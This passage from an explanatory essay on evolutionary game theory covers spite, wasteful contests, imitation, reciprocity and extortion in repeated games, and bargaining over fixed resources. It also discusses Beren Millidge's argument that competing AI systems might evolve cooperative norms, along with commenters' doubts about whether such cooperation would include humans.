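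Selection can even remove cooperation that benefits the cooperator. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) describes a game in which each agent can put 1 into a common pool, which is then multiplied and shared equally. Suppose there are two agents and the pool is tripled. An agent that puts in 1 gets 1.5 back from its own contribution, so it does better by contributing whatever the other does. But if only one contributes, it gains 0.5 while the other gains 1.5. The free rider would have gained 2 by contributing too, but selection between the two favours it because it gained more than its partner.

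Chalub and Souza call a strategy "insuperable" if no opponent can earn more than an agent that uses it, and prove that every symmetric two-player game has one. In Hawk-Dove, the insuperable strategy is to play hawk, however severe the injuries are. With the payoffs used earlier, a population of hawks resists a single dove if there are two or three agents in total, but not if there are four. When Chalub and Souza set the value of the prize to 3 and the loss from injury to 10, selection helped a single hawk take over from doves only in populations of up to about 13 agents.

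### Contests for a prize

Competition for relative success can be very wasteful when agents fight over a prize. In Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, N agents compete for a prize worth V. Each uses up its effort whether it wins or not, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In the Nash equilibrium, where every agent maximises its own expected payoff, each spends (N − 1)V/N². Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, found that the evolutionarily stable effort is higher. It is V/N in this version of the contest, so the agents together spend as much as the prize is worth.

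Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100. In the Nash equilibrium, each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. A mutant that spends 50 against a resident that spends 25 wins two-thirds of the time and expects a net gain of 16.7. This is less than it would have earned by spending 25, but the resident's expected gain falls further, to 8.3, so the mutant's type spreads. Once both spend 50, neither expects to gain anything. An agent that went back to spending 25 would expect to gain 8.3, but its rival would expect 16.7, so the lower-spending type would die out.

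| Number of agents | Nash effort, each | Nash effort, total | Stable effort, each | Stable effort, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

As the number of agents grows, the motive for spite and the difference between the two kinds of behaviour both disappear in this contest, but it becomes no less wasteful. A hundred agents with no interest in relative success still spend a total of 99 on a prize of 100. They could avoid this waste only by agreeing to spend less. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) shows that two contestants can only gain from mutual altruism and only lose from mutual spite.

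Agents may even spend more together than the prize is worth. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the chance of winning depends on effort raised to the power of 1.5, which increases the advantage of extra effort. The stable effort for two agents is then 75 each, and each expects to lose 25. An agent that quit would lose nothing, but it would fall behind its rival, which would win the prize and gain 25. Sano (2009) objects in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests* that the imitation behind such results is implausible, because it can leave agents worse off than if they had followed their own interests.

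Leininger argues that such agents are not really overspending. The stable effort equals the Nash effort in a contest where the losers have to supply the prize. With two agents, the winner would gain 100 and the loser would lose 100, so the difference between winning and losing would be 200. He thinks contests in nature are generally like this because resources come from a limited stock. His argument fits a fight over territory better than a race to discover something new.

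Selection on relative success can also affect whether agents fight at all. Konrad and Morath (2013) found in *Evolutionary determinants of war* that in small groups, such as neighbouring countries, evolutionarily stable preferences lead agents to reject a wider range of peaceful divisions than they would in a Nash equilibrium.

### Copying the most successful rival

Selection on relative success can also work through imitation. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that firms in the same market eliminate all profit if they copy whichever firm did best in the last period and occasionally make mistakes.

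*Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) uses a market in which three firms have no production costs and the price is 120 minus their total output. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 20 and earns 1,200. If each firm maximises its own profit given the others' output, each produces 30 and earns 900.

Now suppose one of these firms produces 40 by mistake. The price falls from 30 to 20, so that firm earns 800 and the others earn 600 each. It has reduced its own profit, but it is now the most successful firm, and the others copy it. When all three produce 40, the price is zero and nobody earns anything. A firm that cut its output back to 30 would earn 300, but its rivals would earn 400 each, so the others would not copy it. Customers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

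The result depends on whom the firms copy. If they also look at other markets, they see that firms producing 30 earned 900, while the firm that produced 40 earned only 800, so they do not copy its higher output. Apesteguia and colleagues tested this with 162 people who played for 60 rounds without knowing how the payoffs worked. Competition was fiercest among participants who saw only their own opponents' results. Those who saw only other groups' results produced roughly 30, and those who saw both were in between.

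The theory's prediction depends on the firms having the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that if costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all firms produce the same output will occur some of the time in the long run. But the zero-profit outcome still predicted behaviour well in their experiments. Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega-Redondo's result to other games, including contests for a prize and the use of shared resources.

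Firms might also stop imitating. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) models firms that can switch between copying the best firm and choosing the most profitable response to what their rivals did last time. In the long run, either all firms imitate, or all respond to their rivals and earn the normal Nash profit. Imitators can have an advantage because the other firms cut their output when imitators expand, as the selfish fishers did when they met a spiteful one. But firms judge each rule by its average past profit, and imitators who have competed their profits away can have a poor record.

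### Spite in small populations

The biologist William Hamilton saw in the early 1970s that selection could favour spite in small populations, but he thought this hardly mattered because a population that small was already in danger. He described spite in such populations as "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

Smead and Forber tested this argument in simulations where the population could grow, shrink or die out. An agent's chance of reproducing rose with its payoff, and its chance of dying rose as the population approached the environment's capacity. In one version, a spiteful act reduced the actor's payoff by 0.01 and its victim's by 0.7, so spite was advantageous in populations of fewer than 71.

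With these numbers and a capacity of 200, a peaceful population should settle at about 160 agents and a spiteful one at about 20. Spite can therefore keep a population small enough for spite to remain advantageous. In the simulations, spite regularly took over at this capacity when it reduced the spiteful agent's own fitness only slightly, and the risk of extinction was not overwhelming. At a capacity of 100 or less, extinction was a serious threat, as Hamilton had argued. At a capacity of 400, peaceful agents usually won.

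Agents that harmed only other types did much better. When they could reliably recognise their own type, they came to dominate in at least 89 per cent of the runs in the main set of simulations. Like the handshakers discussed earlier, they do not harm each other, so the harm stops once they take over. They also did well when they had to rely on signals that other types could send. With a capacity of 200 and a cost of 0.05, they made up about 62 per cent of the population on average. Smead and Forber add that Laurent Lehmann and colleagues found in 2009 that conditional harm evolves more easily than conditional help.

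In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) show that indiscriminate harm spreads only if it increases the attacker's own number of surviving offspring, which makes it selfish rather than spiteful. Spite requires an attacker to pick out victims that are less closely related to it than the bystanders are. The paper builds on a 2006 model by Lehmann and colleagues in which a fixed number of offspring can survive, so if a victim has fewer surviving offspring, others have more. The attacker's own offspring take some of the freed places, and their share is large in a small population.

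The victim suffers equally under either name, but the distinction shows that the attacker benefits because its victim leaves room for others. The attacker loses this advantage if there is already plenty of unused room.

### Prejudice and the ultimatum game

Spite can also become common in large populations if agents treat their own type differently from others. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, studied this in the ultimatum game, where one agent proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case neither gets anything. Each agent plays both roles. In the main example, it starts with a high or low offer (0.5 or 0.1 of the sum) and a high or low demand, which is the smallest share it will accept. Patra and colleagues call an agent spiteful if it makes low offers but has high demands.

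Some agents are also prejudiced. They raise low offers and reduce high demands when they meet another prejudiced agent, and do the opposite with everyone else. Once the size of this adjustment, which measures the strength of the prejudice, reached 0.2, the share of spiteful agents jumped. Under strong selection in a population of 100, that share reached about half. The jump became sharper as the population grew, so it is not a small-population effect.

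The threshold is the point at which two prejudiced spiteful agents can make a deal. Each starts by offering 0.1 and demanding 0.5. With an adjustment of 0.15, they offer 0.25 but demand 0.35, so both deals fail. With an adjustment of 0.25, they offer 0.35 and demand 0.25, so both deals succeed. Patra and colleagues found no such jump when agents were hostile to outsiders but did not favour their own type.

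There is therefore less conflict than the large share of spiteful agents suggests. Under the same conditions, nearly the whole population became prejudiced, and above the threshold, prejudiced agents always reach agreement with one another. Their spite wastes resources only when they meet the few remaining unprejudiced agents.

### Which rivals count

A large total population doesn't prevent spite if agents compete mainly with the few they can harm. Male fig wasps fight over the females inside a single fig, and Patel and colleagues report that they fight much harder when the fig contains fewer males. The number of wasps in the rest of the forest makes little difference. In a model of bacteria, *Spite Versus Cheats* finds that selection favours spite most when competition is local and the spiteful strain is neither very rare nor very common in its patch. A rare strain can do little damage,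 and a common one has few rivals left to harm.

Spite does not always require a tiny local group to evolve. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* describes a model in which agents damage the environment for those who come after them, even though this also harms the agents themselves. Such spite could evolve in the model with local populations of 50.

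Tournament organisers can choose which rivals each entrant is ranked against. In a round-robin tournament, an entrant's ranking depends partly on the scores of opponents it can harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* proposes dividing the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays only members of the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it cannot improve its rank by lowering an opponent's score. For similar reasons, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that developers avoid selecting AI agents for their relative performance in multi-agent tasks.

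Rankings can create a small contest within a large population. If a hundred agents compete but only the best one survives, the two leaders may each have only one rival that matters. A leader that gives up 1 unit of payoff to reduce that rival's payoff by 3 could win as a result, although its payoff would fall relative to the average of the other 99. The incentive to do this is stronger if the winner can prevent all later competition, because it would face no retaliation and lose no future trade. But if the leaders weaken each other too much, the agent in third place wins.

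### Room to grow

If resources are growing, agents can expand without taking anyone else's place. Suppose two islands have two agents each, and every agent starts with 100 units of resources. On the first island, one agent uses 10 units to make its neighbour lose 30, which leaves them with 90 and 70. On the second island, the agents trade and end up with 120 each. The attacker now has more than its neighbour, but its share of the total across both islands has fallen from 25 to 22.5 per cent, while each trader's has risen to 30 per cent. This puts the attacker at a disadvantage if all four agents later compete with one another.

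The traders have this advantage only while they can keep attackers away. If an attacker moved to the second island before the two populations mixed, it could get ahead of its neighbour there too. Growth therefore weakens the argument for spite most when peaceful agents can expand out of reach of hostile ones, or can defend what they have gained.

Treating every game as zero-sum need not make an agent aggressive either. Maximin, the rule of choosing the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, is rational in zero-sum games. In the earlier Hawk-Dove game, a maximin agent plays dove, because a dove never loses anything, while a hawk risks injury. Two maximin agents therefore share the prize without a fight. Hawks can still exploit them in this game, but Hargreaves Heap and Seven constructed other positive-sum games in which maximin agents can invade a population of Nash players and then resist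 invasion by Nash players.

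## Repeated dealings and the stability of reciprocity

Agents that expect to meet again can make their next choice depend on what the other did last time, so defecting now lowers the defector's payoff later. They can do this without seeing each other's preferences or code. Repetition makes cooperation possible between selfish strangers, but it also allows many other outcomes, and populations tend to move from one outcome to another.

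### What another round changes

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, who gets 0. Suppose that after every round there is another with probability δ, so that a pair plays 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. One agent cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects forever. A partner that always cooperates earns a total of 3/(1 − δ), while a partner that defects earns 5 at once and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

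3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat of permanent defection therefore sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. It fails if both agents know which round is the last, however many rounds there are. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) gives the standard argument. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both agents defect there. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

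A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in the early 1980s. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) found in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that this success depended on the design of the tournament, the measure of success and the exact payoffs. Because tit-for-tat forgives, it needs a longer future to deter defection than the threat of permanent defection does. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn, which is more than steady cooperation earns unless δ is at least two-thirds.

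Tit-for-tat can spread among defectors if it is common enough. With ten expected rounds (δ = 0.9), the average totals for the agent on the left are:

| | against tit-for-tat | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Defector | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat earns nothing in its first round against a defector and 1 in each of the next nine. If s is the share of tit-for-tat in the population, it earns 30s + 9(1 − s) on average, and a defector earns 14s + 10(1 − s). Tit-for-tat does better when 17s is greater than 1, so its share must be above about 6 per cent.

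Tit-for-tat spreads among defectors once its share of the population exceeds 1/(2n − 3), where n is the expected number of rounds. This threshold is a third with three rounds and about 0.5 per cent with a hundred. Tit-for-tat can also spread when rare if its players tend to meet each other. With ten rounds, a relatedness of about 5 per cent is enough. Below these thresholds, defectors keep tit-for-tat out, so repetition makes cooperation stable against defectors, but defection remains stable too.

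### How cooperation collapses and returns

In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that Axelrod was too confident in his conclusions about reciprocity. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an agent that always cooperates earns exactly what everyone else does. Selection cannot remove such agents, so their numbers can rise by chance, as the mice did among retaliators in Maynard Smith and Price's model.

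These unconditional cooperators make the population vulnerable to defectors. With ten expected rounds, a defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, while the residents earn 30 against each other. A defector therefore does better than the residents once unconditional cooperators exceed 44 per cent of the population. Defectors then multiply by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. If tit-for-tat is still above its threshold of 6 per cent when the unconditional cooperators have disappeared, it can recover; otherwise, defection takes over.

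Defection can collapse in a similar way. García and van Veelen describe a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among defectors it always defects, so it too can spread by drift. A mutant that cooperates twice before it starts copying earns only 8.1 against a defector, but it earns 27 against the suspicious type, which copies its cooperation from the second round on. Defectors and the suspicious type all earn 10 against each other, so the mutant can invade once the suspicious type makes up about 10 per cent of the population.

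García and van Veelen proved that if the future matters enough, every equilibrium of the repeated game has some neutral mutant that allows a second mutant to invade when it could not have done so alone. They also ran simulations that set no limit on how complicated strategies could become through mutation. Neutral mutants enabled more than 80 per cent of the transitions between equilibria in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. The proof covers every deterministic strategy, so more intelligent strategies would not end the cycles.

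### Mistakes

Agents sometimes defect by accident, and tit-for-tat handles this badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In a very long game with rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. An unconditional cooperator resumes cooperation with its partner straight away, so mistakes give it an advantage over tit-for-tat, and it no longer needs luck to spread. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* shows a population of 100 moving from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators, whom defectors then exploit.

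In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported the success of a strategy that repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two agents using this strategy defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. But the strategy cooperates every other round with an agent that always defects. With ten expected rounds, a defector earns about 31 against it, slightly more than the 30 that each agent using the strategy earns against another, so defectors can invade.

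Mistakes can also make a strategy stable. In a population that never errs, retaliation is never tested, so agents that would not retaliate can drift in. If mistakes occasionally produce every situation, selection can act on how agents respond to each one. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Mistakes can therefore stabilise defection as well as cooperation. Permanent defection meets the same condition, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with one that will defect regardless.

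### How long cooperation lasts

A population that cycles may still spend almost all of its time cooperating. How much it cooperates depends heavily on the supply of new strategies. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) found that mutation turned a model in which defectors win into one with lasting cycles and a good deal of cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for the infinitely repeated game.

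*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) studied much larger populations. Agents played endlessly repeated games using strategies that depended on the last one or two rounds. They then either switched to a random new strategy or compared payoffs with another agent and sometimes copied its strategy. In one version of the game, helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount, b. With 1,000 agents, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the population cooperated nearly all the time. With a mutation rate below 0.01 per cent, it defected more often than it cooperated.

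Frequent mutation shortens periods of defection because reciprocators appear sooner. In a large population, it also maintains many kinds of reciprocator, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. In a population of 100, however, more mutation makes cooperation collapse sooner, and Nowak found that small populations tended to fail. The result also depends on which new strategies appear. Nowak's mutations favoured nearly deterministic strategies, and spreading mutations evenly over all possible strategies made the process much less efficient.

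Some of these agents also learned to take turns. When the combined payoff is higher if one agent cooperates and the other defects than if both cooperate, two agents do best by alternating roles. In some games in the same family as Hawk-Dove, agents that remembered only one round settled on a less efficient pattern. One agent kept the better role for a long time, which is not necessarily inefficient, but after a mistake the pair stayed for a while in mutual defection or, in other games, mutual cooperation. Agents that remembered two rounds found efficient arrangements.

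### Extortion

Repetition can also support very unequal relationships. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the opponent does. A player using an extortionate strategy of this kind ensures that their gain over the mutual defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain.

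*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in which the multiple is three. The extortioner always defects after its opponent defects. After its opponent cooperates, it cooperates 69 per cent of the time if it also cooperated in that round, and 54 per cent of the time if it defected. With the payoffs used here, if the opponent always defects, both players earn 1. If the opponent always cooperates, it earns about 1.91 and the extortioner earns 3.73. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, even though it earns less than the extortioner.

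An extortioner holds its gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at three times its opponent's gain. When two extortioners meet, this is possible only if neither gains anything, so each earns 1. An unconditional cooperator among them earns 1.91. It earns less than each extortioner it meets but more than extortioners earn on average, so in a large population it multiplies. Extortioners can then profit from these cooperators, as hawks do from doves, and a population of only these two types would settle at about 44 per cent extortioners. But a defector would earn about 3.2 a round in that mixture, compared with 2.5 for the others, so the mixture would not last.

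Beating one's opponent matters more in a small population. When everyone plays everyone else, a single unconditional cooperator among extortioners earns less than they do in a population of two or three, the same in a population of four, and more in a population of five or more. A larger multiple raises the population size at which the cooperator catches up. The same effect made spite advantageous among a few rivals.

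Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that large evolving populations move from extortion to generosity. A generous strategy ensures that its own loss, compared with mutual cooperation, is a multiple of its opponent's. In the version McAvoy and colleagues describe, a defector earns 2.23 against a generous agent, which earns 0.69. The defector wins every such match, but it cannot spread while it is rare because generous agents earn 3 with each other. Yandell reports in *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* that a selfish strategy in another study did well at first but failed as the population evolved.

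Extortion also depends on the victim's willingness to accept a bad deal. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. Cooperating more would have earned them the same extra money against a strongly extortionate program as against a strongly generous one. Cooperation rose from 31 to 85 per cent against the generous program, but it ended at 33 per cent against the extortionate one. Selection could favour such refusals if they made extortion unprofitable, but the refusers lose money in the meantime. In a related experiment, participants who knew that they faced a computer did not distinguish between generous and extortionate programs in this way.

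### When selfish learning loses

An agent may also adjust its strategy to each partner instead of inheriting a fixed one. McAvoy and colleagues asked which way of learning would survive. In their main example, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Two agents start with random strategies for responding to the last round and repeatedly consider small changes. A selfish learner adopts changes that raise its own payoff.

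When both learners were selfish, only about 6 per cent of pairs ended up cooperating, and nearly all the rest ended in mutual defection. When one learner instead used fairness-mediated team learning, more than 99 per cent of pairs cooperated. Under this rule, if the two payoffs are close, the agent usually adopts changes that raise their total. If the payoffs are far apart, it usually adopts changes that bring them closer together.

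The rule can lead a pair out of mutual defection as follows:

- Both agents earn the same low payoff, so the team learner tries to raise the total and starts to cooperate occasionally.
- The selfish learner benefits without changing its behaviour, and the payoffs become unequal.
- The team learner now tries to reduce the difference, so it cooperates less after its partner has defected.
- Its cooperation has become conditional, and at some point the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too.

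The rule has to value both the total payoff and equality. Learners that cared only about the total let their partners exploit them, and learners that cared only about equality often stayed at equal but low payoffs. Learners that combined fairness with selfishness did little better than purely selfish ones.

McAvoy and colleagues then applied the replicator equation to the learning rules. If agents had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies before selection acted on their payoffs, selfish learning won, because the team learner sacrifices something at the start. With slightly more, either rule could keep out the other. After about 60 chances, team learning spread from a tiny share and eliminated selfish learning. Although a selfish learner always earned at least as much as the team learner it was paired with, team learning won because a team learner paired with a selfish learner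 earned more than two selfish learners earned with each other.

The advantage was smaller in some other games. In one prisoner's dilemma, where taking turns was worse than mutual defection, pairs with a team learner cooperated in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent for two selfish learners. In games where selfish learners already reached the highest total payoff, team learning had no lasting advantage. Selection also did not reduce unfairness in those games, because when both partners are of the same type, an unequal split leaves that type's average payoff unchanged.

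The study shows that pure selfishness can lose to a concern for others when partners stay together long enough. The evolutionary competition included only two rules, so it does not show that team learning would survive against every rival. The researchers also tuned the team learner's tolerance for inequality to each game, although a single value gave similar results. The team learner must judge how a change would affect its partner's payoff as well as its own, which is harder if the partner can hide what it earns.

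### Millidge's case for cooperation

In a December 2025 talk, published in January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge applied this kind of reasoning to a future with many competing AI systems. Millidge argues that competition produced human kindness, because a group whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who fight alone. Groups then need ways to stop members from cheating, and Millidge thinks anger, envy and moral rules serve this purpose. Competing AI systems might develop something similar, contrary to the common fear that unrestrained competition would remove every value that does not help an agent to multiply.

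Millidge expects this only under certain conditions, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, memory, communication and limited computation. The repeated-game models support some of these conditions better than others.

Reciprocity is more stable between agents of **roughly equal power**, because a threat to stop cooperating works only if it would hurt the other side. In the earlier calculation, a defector fell back to 1 a round once its partner stopped cooperating. If a powerful agent could get 2.8 a round without its partner's help, the chance of another round would have to be at least 91 per cent, instead of 50, to keep it cooperating. If it could get 3 or more, threatening to stop cooperating would never work. Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any other but weaker than all of them combined, so weaker agents could form a coalition against it. They would still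 need a reason to punish it for mistreating someone else.

Unequal ability is less of a problem if both sides still need each other. McAvoy and colleagues tested a game in which one player's help was worth 2 and the other's was worth 5. With a measure of fairness adjusted for this difference, a team learner and a selfish learner reached a fair and efficient outcome in more than 99 per cent of runs.

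Reciprocity requires gains from trade, but the gains can be small. Nowak's populations still cooperated at high rates when helpers gave up 99.7 per cent of what their partners gained. Cooperation required larger populations as the helper's loss approached the partner's gain. When the two are equal, helping only moves payoff from one agent to the other, so reciprocity has no benefit. Nowak's games never end, however. In games that can end, even the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation at 99.7 per cent only if agents expect more than about 330 further dealings. Millidge worries that an AI system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers would have less to trade than humans, who want many things. The two systems could still gain by not destroying the metal they both need.

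**Memory.** Reciprocity requires agents to recognise those they have dealt with, or to learn about them from others. Long memories are not essential, since remembering one or two rounds was enough in Nowak's simulations. They also don't make cooperation permanent, since the cycles that García and van Veelen describe occur whatever agents can remember. No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is best against every population, although Millidge calls a forgiving form of tit-for-tat the optimal one. An AI system that could return under a new name would escape its record, however good its partners' memories were.

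**Communication.** Two agents can learn to cooperate without communicating, as all the simulations above show, but communication probably matters more in large groups. McAvoy and colleagues note that an agent in a group can often punish a defector only by withholding cooperation from everyone, which also hurts those who cooperated. Agents that can communicate could agree on whom to punish, but they could also lie, and they would still have an incentive to cheat. Millidge expects AI systems to share their internal states directly and monitor one another closely, which would help only if they could not fake what they share.

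Millidge argues that moral rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for agents that cannot work out the consequences of every act. Agents with unlimited computation might still cooperate, but they would recalculate each time whether to defect. Limited computation can help agents cooperate. García and van Veelen note that if agents cannot count well enough to recognise the last round, the argument for defecting from the start no longer applies.

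A commenter on the talk objected that people often drop habits that have stopped being useful, and that doing so takes very little intelligence. Unlike an agent that valued friendship for its own sake, one that is friendly only because friendliness benefits it would betray its allies soon after circumstances changed, whether it had been following a rule of thumb or calculating. McAvoy and colleagues' results suggest that selection can sometimes favour agents that really aim at a shared benefit. But a selfish agent with enough foresight could imitate the team learner and stop when the relationship was about to end.

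### Who is left out

Several commenters accepted that AI systems might cooperate with one another but doubted that they would cooperate with humans. One pointed to how humans treat other species, which have little power to retaliate. Another compared a society of cooperating AI systems to a world of corporations that can make agreements and build reputations, but where there might be nobody whose life matters. In reply, a defender of the talk conceded that cooperation need not involve humans or resemble what people value.

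The models of reciprocity support this objection. Suppose a stronger agent loses 1 each time it helps a weaker one, and the weaker agent can give back at most 0.5. The stronger agent then loses by the exchange, however many times they meet. If it can offer a smaller favour, losing only 0.1, both could still gain, so weakness alone does not rule out a deal. The weaker agent is in more danger if the stronger one can take what it has without giving anything in return.

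Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems so that people can take part, and making as many AI systems as possible share values that are good for humans. The second proposal depends less on reciprocity, because an agent that cares about humans has a reason to help them even if they can do nothing for it. Millidge also raises the possibility in the talk that AI systems merge into larger minds, which would change who the parties are.

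## How selection shapes bargaining over a fixed stock

Reciprocity works when agents can help each other. But they often want something that exists in a fixed amount, such as territory or computing hardware, so more for one side means less for the other. Even then, both sides can gain from a deal, because fighting over it usually destroys part of its value.

### The range of deals that beat war

In the earlier example of two agents competing for hardware, a fight would destroy 20 of the 100 units and give each side an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each could expect 40. Any split that gives each side more than 40 is therefore better for both than fighting.

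Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, states this more generally. Let p be the probability that the first side would win, and let a and b be the damage a war would do to the first and second side, as fractions of the prize's value. Both sides then prefer peace to war if the first side gets a share between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. The range also shifts in favour of the side more likely to win. If the first side would win 80 per cent of the time and a war would do each side damage worth 10 of the 100 units, the first side will accept nothing below 70, and the second will give up as much as 90.

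The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling, which may not hold under selection. If a lineage dies out unless it gets at least 60 units, both sides die out if they split the 100 units equally, while a war gives each an even chance of getting 80. A coin toss for all 100 would be better still, but only if the loser accepted the result.

Like the gains from any other deal, the range also disappears in a population of two, where only relative success counts.

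### Why rational sides may still fight

Fearon asks why sides that know war is wasteful sometimes fail to find a deal. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not. In his example, two sides bargain over $100, and a war costs each $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no split can satisfy both. They could avoid this by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

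The same problem can lead to war even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose each has an even chance of winning 100 units, and a war would cost side A 10. It would cost side B either 5 or 30, and only B knows which. A makes one final offer:

- If A offers 45, B accepts in either case, and A keeps 55.
- If A offers 20, B accepts if war would cost it 30, and A keeps 80. Otherwise B fights, and A expects 40.

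A does better with the lower offer if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that war would cost B 30. B can't deter that offer by announcing that war would cost it only 5, because it would say so whether or not it were true. A might learn B's true cost by reading its code, if the code were complete and hard to fake.

Fearon's other main reason is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose a territory yields 100 units a year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. A war costs each side 10 units. A and B are equally likely to win a war today, but from next year B would win 90 per cent of the time. A expects 490 from fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year, and next year war would be worth only 80 to it, so B would have no reason to leave it much more than that. Both would prefer to share the territory equally for ten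 years, which would give each 500, but B would break that agreement once it was stronger, so A attacks now.

An advantage to striking first causes a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, each side expects 60 from a surprise attack on a prize of 100, and no split gives both sides that much. For a related reason, hawks did well in Maynard Smith and Price's model when a single blow usually decided the fight. Fearon adds that some concessions, such as strategic territory, make the side that receives them stronger in the next dispute.

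Some prizes, such as a throne, also seem impossible to divide. Fearon finds this explanation weaker, since sides can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery also depends on commitment. In the first example, a side that loses the toss gets nothing if it accepts the result and can expect 40 if it fights.

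### Greedy and modest agents

Even with full information and binding promises, the sides have to choose among the many deals that both prefer to war, and each wants the one that favours it most. The standard model of this problem is the Nash demand game. Two agents each demand part of a stock without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the stock, both get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything.

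Let the stock be 10 units and the possible demands 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The payoffs to the agent on the left are:

| | against modest | against fair | against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (demands 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fair (demands 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Greedy (demands 7.5) | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

A population in which everyone demands half is evolutionarily stable, because everyone earns 5, while a modest mutant would earn 2.5 and a greedy one would earn nothing.

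But a mixture of modest and greedy agents is stable too. If m is the share of modest agents, a modest agent always earns 2.5 and a greedy agent earns 7.5m, so the two earn the same when m is one third. If greedy agents make up more than two thirds of the population, they meet each other so often that they earn less than modest agents, and their share falls, much as the share of hawks does in the Hawk-Dove game.

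A fair mutant in this mixture can make a deal only with the modest third of the population. It earns 5 × 1/3, or about 1.67, which is less than the 2.5 that everyone else earns, so it dies out. The population is stuck at half the payoff it could have. Four in nine meetings are between two greedy agents, and all 10 units go to waste. When two modest agents meet, they leave 5 units unclaimed.

The same happens with other pairs of demands that add to 10. If the lower demand is l and the higher is h, the mixture settles where a fraction l/h of the population is modest, and everyone earns l on average. A fair mutant earns 5l/h, which is less than l because h is greater than 5.

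### How often fairness wins

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used computer simulations in the 1990s to see which of these states populations reach. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports 100,000 runs of the replicator equation for agents dividing ten dimes, with each run starting from a random mixture of demands. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula above.

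| Final state | Runs | Share of modest agents | Average payoff (dimes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand 5 | 62,209 | – | 5 |
| Demands of 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 67% | 4 |
| Demands of 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 43% | 3 |
| Demands of 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 25% | 2 |
| Demands of 1 and 9 | 38 | 11% | 1 |

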